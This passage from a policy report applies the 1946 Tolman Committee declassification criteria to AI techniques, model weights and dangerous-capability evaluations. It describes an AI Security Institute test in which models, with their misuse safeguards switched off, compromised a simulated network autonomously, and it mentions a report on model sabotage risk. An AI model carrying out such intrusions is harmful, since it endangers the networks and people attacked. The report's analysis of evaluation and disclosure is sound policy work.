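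Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell companies how to test for nuclear information, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They are asking for something like a classification guide, and a precise one might have to be secret, as the 1946 guide was.

### How much the nuclear precedent supports

Scher and colleagues see earlier agreements and laws as evidence that governments can put such controls in place, but not that the controls will work. The Atomic Energy Act is evidence of the same limited kind. It shows that a democracy can keep a law against publishing privately developed information for decades, with only one serious test in court.

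It is much harder to establish whether the law prevented the spread of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher suggest that its success "may be indirect", and note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no non-state group is publicly known to have one. But a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, and this could explain why the weapons have not spread further.

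Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if AI models let the average person do the same, governments should perhaps focus on the steps that come after the spread of knowledge. Gordin similarly advised controlling uranium instead of information.

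Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium for AI, but they are a weaker bottleneck for research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 at 2025 prices, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need larger, more visible tests to confirm its results.

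The knowledge is also more widely spread than it was in 1945, when one project and its contractors held most of the important secrets. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure is also about human researchers. If AI systems come to do most of the research, as Scher thinks they may, a small group could run many copies of a capable system, and inspectors would have far fewer researchers to interview.

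Advocates of restriction accept that it has drawbacks. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present race is worse, because it could give control of superintelligence to perhaps one to ten people.

Scher and colleagues base their case on a forecast, as the Tolman Committee did. They want a halt that could last for decades, long enough for the damage that the committee expected from prolonged secrecy to appear. They accept this because they believe humanity could recover from most other disasters, but not from losing control of a superintelligence.

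## Testing the committee's rules on AI findings, weights and capability details

AI companies can get detailed advice on how to protect a secret technique, but very little on which techniques to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the policy institute RAND (2026), describes five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Each level is matched to a more capable kind of attacker. The first two are mostly ordinary corporate security. The third adds formal classification, so a company cannot reach it without first deciding what is sensitive. The top two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on researchers' travel. The researchers deliberately leave companies to choose which insights to protect, and a guide like the Tolman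 Committee's is a way to make that choice.

Companies have good reason to keep the list short, because insights are harder to contain than model weights. A company can keep weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, in one place on guarded servers, but an insight exists in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The experts they consulted thought even the least capable attackers could exploit human weaknesses such as careless talk.

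A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief needs chips, data and engineers to exploit it. But the thief can then apply it to every later model.

### Three AI cases

No official body has applied the committee's criteria to AI, so the placements below are this report's own and provisional. They are based on a broad definition of "military security" that includes the danger that criminals or terrorists will use the information to do serious harm.

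| Item | Provisional class | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| A training technique that halves computing cost | II | When others have probably found it, or on a set date |
| The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable available | III | When equally capable models are public, or defenses can cope with them |
| The headline result of a dangerous-capability test | I | Immediately |
| The prompts and software that brought the ability out | II | When safeguards or defenses make them much less useful to attackers |
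| A working attack that the model produced | III | When the affected systems are fixed |

**The training technique.** Releasing a method that halves the cost of training would help science and industry, but it would also let a hostile government or a reckless company get twice as much out of its chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the threefold yearly fall in computing needs amounts to a halving about every eight months. At that average rate, the method is worth about eight months of the whole field's progress, and one that saves 10 percent is worth about five weeks. The 10 percent saving is hardly worth guarding and could go in Class I, but the halving fits Class II, which the committee meant for technology of great peacetime value with a direct bearing on weapons.

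A reviewer should consider who could use a technique as well as how much it saves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication most helps people who are able to use a finding but not to discover it. Few such people will be able to use a technique that helps only in an enormous training run. Thousands could use an inexpensive method for improving a finished model, because a small team can apply it to a model that is already public. The reviewer should therefore treat the inexpensive method more cautiously, even if it looks less impressive as research.

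Outsiders cannot obtain a frontier model's weights through minor experiments, and anyone who gets the file can run the model or retrain it for another purpose. Still, the weights do not fit Class III neatly, since the committee reserved it mostly for information with little scientific or peacetime value. The case for Class III is stronger because a company can sell access to a model without releasing the file, which already gives the public much of the benefit. A reviewer only has to weigh the danger of release against what people would gain by having the file as well, such as the freedom to study the model's internal workings. That gain probably does not justify releasing the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks. If equally capable weights are already public, the same reasoning leads to Class I.

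On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help. The network was more secure than an earlier one that a model had beaten in April, and AISI had not planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

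This headline result belongs in Class I. OpenAI had already given the model its top rating for hacking ability, "Critical", so attackers had little to learn from the result, and organizations that need to improve their defenses had more. The limits of the test also belong in Class I, because the result is misleading without them. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, and no security staff were defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

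The cost figure is harder to classify. It resembles the production figures that the committee put in Class III, since it indicates how many attacks a given budget could buy. But there is a good reason to publish it. A company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know that attacks may soon be cheap, whereas civilians had no practical use for the number of bombs in a stockpile.

Details of method need finer distinctions. The institute has said that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which is general enough to release safely. The exact prompts and software that brought out the ability are more sensitive because they could help someone who has a similar model without safeguards, though other testers need them to check the result. A working attack on software still in use should stay secret until the software's makers have fixed the weakness. A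 single evaluation report can therefore contain material from all three classes, much as a paper on plutonium could in 1946.

### What carries over

Sorting by topic solves a problem for AI researchers who decide alone whether to publish a risky result. They can always argue that another group will publish it soon anyway, and if every group reasons this way, every risky result gets published. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. A shared guide settles that question once for everyone who uses it.

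AI also needs expert reviewers, because only people who know the field can tell a minor improvement in technique from a major one. But the Tolman Committee's scientists leaned toward publication, whereas many of today's AI experts work for companies that profit from secrecy. The committee gave the central office a duty to promote release, and that duty would therefore matter more in AI than it did in 1946. Without it, a reviewer at a company would have good reason to withhold anything that might help a competitor.

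The committee expected the balance of its criteria to change but set no timetable, and an AI guide needs one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so an annual review of the guide would be too slow and a quarterly one would be more sensible. Each Class II item could also have an expiry date, after which the company would publish it unless a reviewer justified renewing the restriction.

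### Compilations and announcements

Manley's reviewers disagreed about whether harmless facts become dangerous when someone collects them. The closest equivalent in AI is a technical report that combines dozens of published training methods into a recipe that works. Each method may belong in Class I, but finding out which ones work well together can take many expensive experiments. In that case, a reviewer should classify the combination as a separate finding. Withholding a survey that only lists the methods would achieve little, because anyone with a good language model can now produce a similar list quickly.

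The reviewers also worried that a measurement revealed more when it came from Los Alamos than from a university. This concern is stronger in AI, because when a leading company announces that it uses a technique, its rivals learn that the technique works at full scale, which they could not learn from their own small experiments. A reviewer could reduce this risk by letting the company publish the method without saying which products use it.

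Keeping a technique secret only works if outsiders cannot see it for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, as an idea that outsiders easily notice and copy. A company that sells such a model reveals the idea, so in practice it makes a declassification decision whenever it launches a product, whether or not a reviewer has looked at it.

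### Where the rules break down

The committee wrote its rules for information that people would read and then have to act on. Publishing elementary reactor theory did not give anyone a reactor, and a rival who read the Smyth Report still needed years to build factories. Published weights are a working model that anyone with enough chips can download and run. The company cannot recall them, and although nobody could recall the many facts the committee released either, those facts took far more work to use.

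A better reply is to take weights out of the guide and control them as governments control uranium. A company can then widen access to the model in stages and withdraw that access if something goes wrong. According to Thesis9, OpenAI now offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests, but only to approved security users. Publishing the weights in stages offers much less protection. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding back the original was futile.

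The committee also had the advantage of working for the only country with the bomb. Rival AI companies and countries already hold much of the same knowledge, and some of them publish their models' weights. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. Its measurements do not show whether open-weight models will match the leading models' most recent jumps in ability.

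The committee's criteria can partly handle this, since they favor releasing what others already know or could easily find out. But companies keep their best techniques secret from each other, so a reviewer at one company often cannot know whether others have found the same thing. A secret can also be worth keeping even if some rivals have it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. A foreign intelligence service may already have a technique that a small criminal group could not develop.

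AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, make the Smyth Report's test of 15 scientists and one year less useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one scientist, in a little under two years. Anyone with enough chips could then run 15 copies or 15,000. Almost any software technique might pass the test, which would make it useless.

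METR's other results suggest that this may take longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. Models are evidently still much weaker at research that requires judgment than at coding. But rediscovering a method requires less judgment than discovering it. A rival who reads that a company has halved its training costs knows that a method exists and can check each attempt against the announced saving, which makes the work much closer to what agents already do well.

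The best fix is probably to keep the test but change its terms. Before classifying a technique, a company could give the best public AI agents everything outsiders already know and a fixed computing budget, then see whether they reproduce the technique within a month. Tolman and Smyth had to guess what their 15 scientists could do, but a company could run this experiment. It would have to repeat it whenever a much better model came out.

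The most serious gap in the criteria is that they do not separately consider whether information helps defenders. This mattered little for the committee because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the design of a centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, does not help anyone build a better bunker. Software is different, because a programmer who learns of a weakness can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. They thought AI would usually fall between these cases. For example, criminals had used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and people's habit of trusting a familiar voice is hard to change. In 2020 they tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

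Models have since become very good at hacking, the area where, by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publication should help defenders most. Their argument therefore supports publishing AISI's headline result. It supports publishing a specific weakness less strongly, because a fix that takes weeks may come too late if attackers have agents that can break into a network within a day.

The committee's list could have a ninth positive criterion, for information that helps defenders or safety researchers more than it helps attackers. A reviewer would have to ask whether a good defense exists and whether people would adopt it. However, authors might claim this credit for almost anything. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. They found that articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterward. An attacker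 with the same detector could use it to select the most convincing fakes, so a reviewer should not assume that a defensive tool is safe to publish.

### Who decides now

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, advised researchers to consider possible harms before publishing, but following the advice was voluntary. Developers still make most release decisions themselves. For example, OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" hacking ability, which includes planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. It then judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the definition, and decided who could use the model and with what safeguards. AISI tested the model before launch and later said the results supported the rating, but OpenAI made the decision to launch.

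Some outside evaluators see evidence that the public does not. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, figures on its computing use and interviews with staff for a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company.

In the resulting report, published in November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz. The report also shows how much redaction can matter. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove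 confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

In the committee's terms, Anthropic treated the conclusions as Class I and most of the best evidence as Class II or III. Its reason could be safety, since faster progress elsewhere may be dangerous, but it could equally be competition, and readers cannot tell which. The committee's closest criterion to competition was harm to the government's patent position, which it listed separately from military security. AI companies could likewise label each redaction as commercial or security-related.

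METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, a right that would have been useful in 1946. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had also read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's published review discussed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Readers of such reviews at least know that something is missing, whereas the officials who kept the radiation experiments secret in 1947 did not have to tell anyone that they had done so.

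But METR could not overrule Anthropic, whereas the 1946 procedure at least sent such disagreements to a more senior scientist. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full METR report, which would let legislators judge the evidence without publishing it. Groves had similarly asked the Tolman Committee which qualified people should receive information that remained secret.
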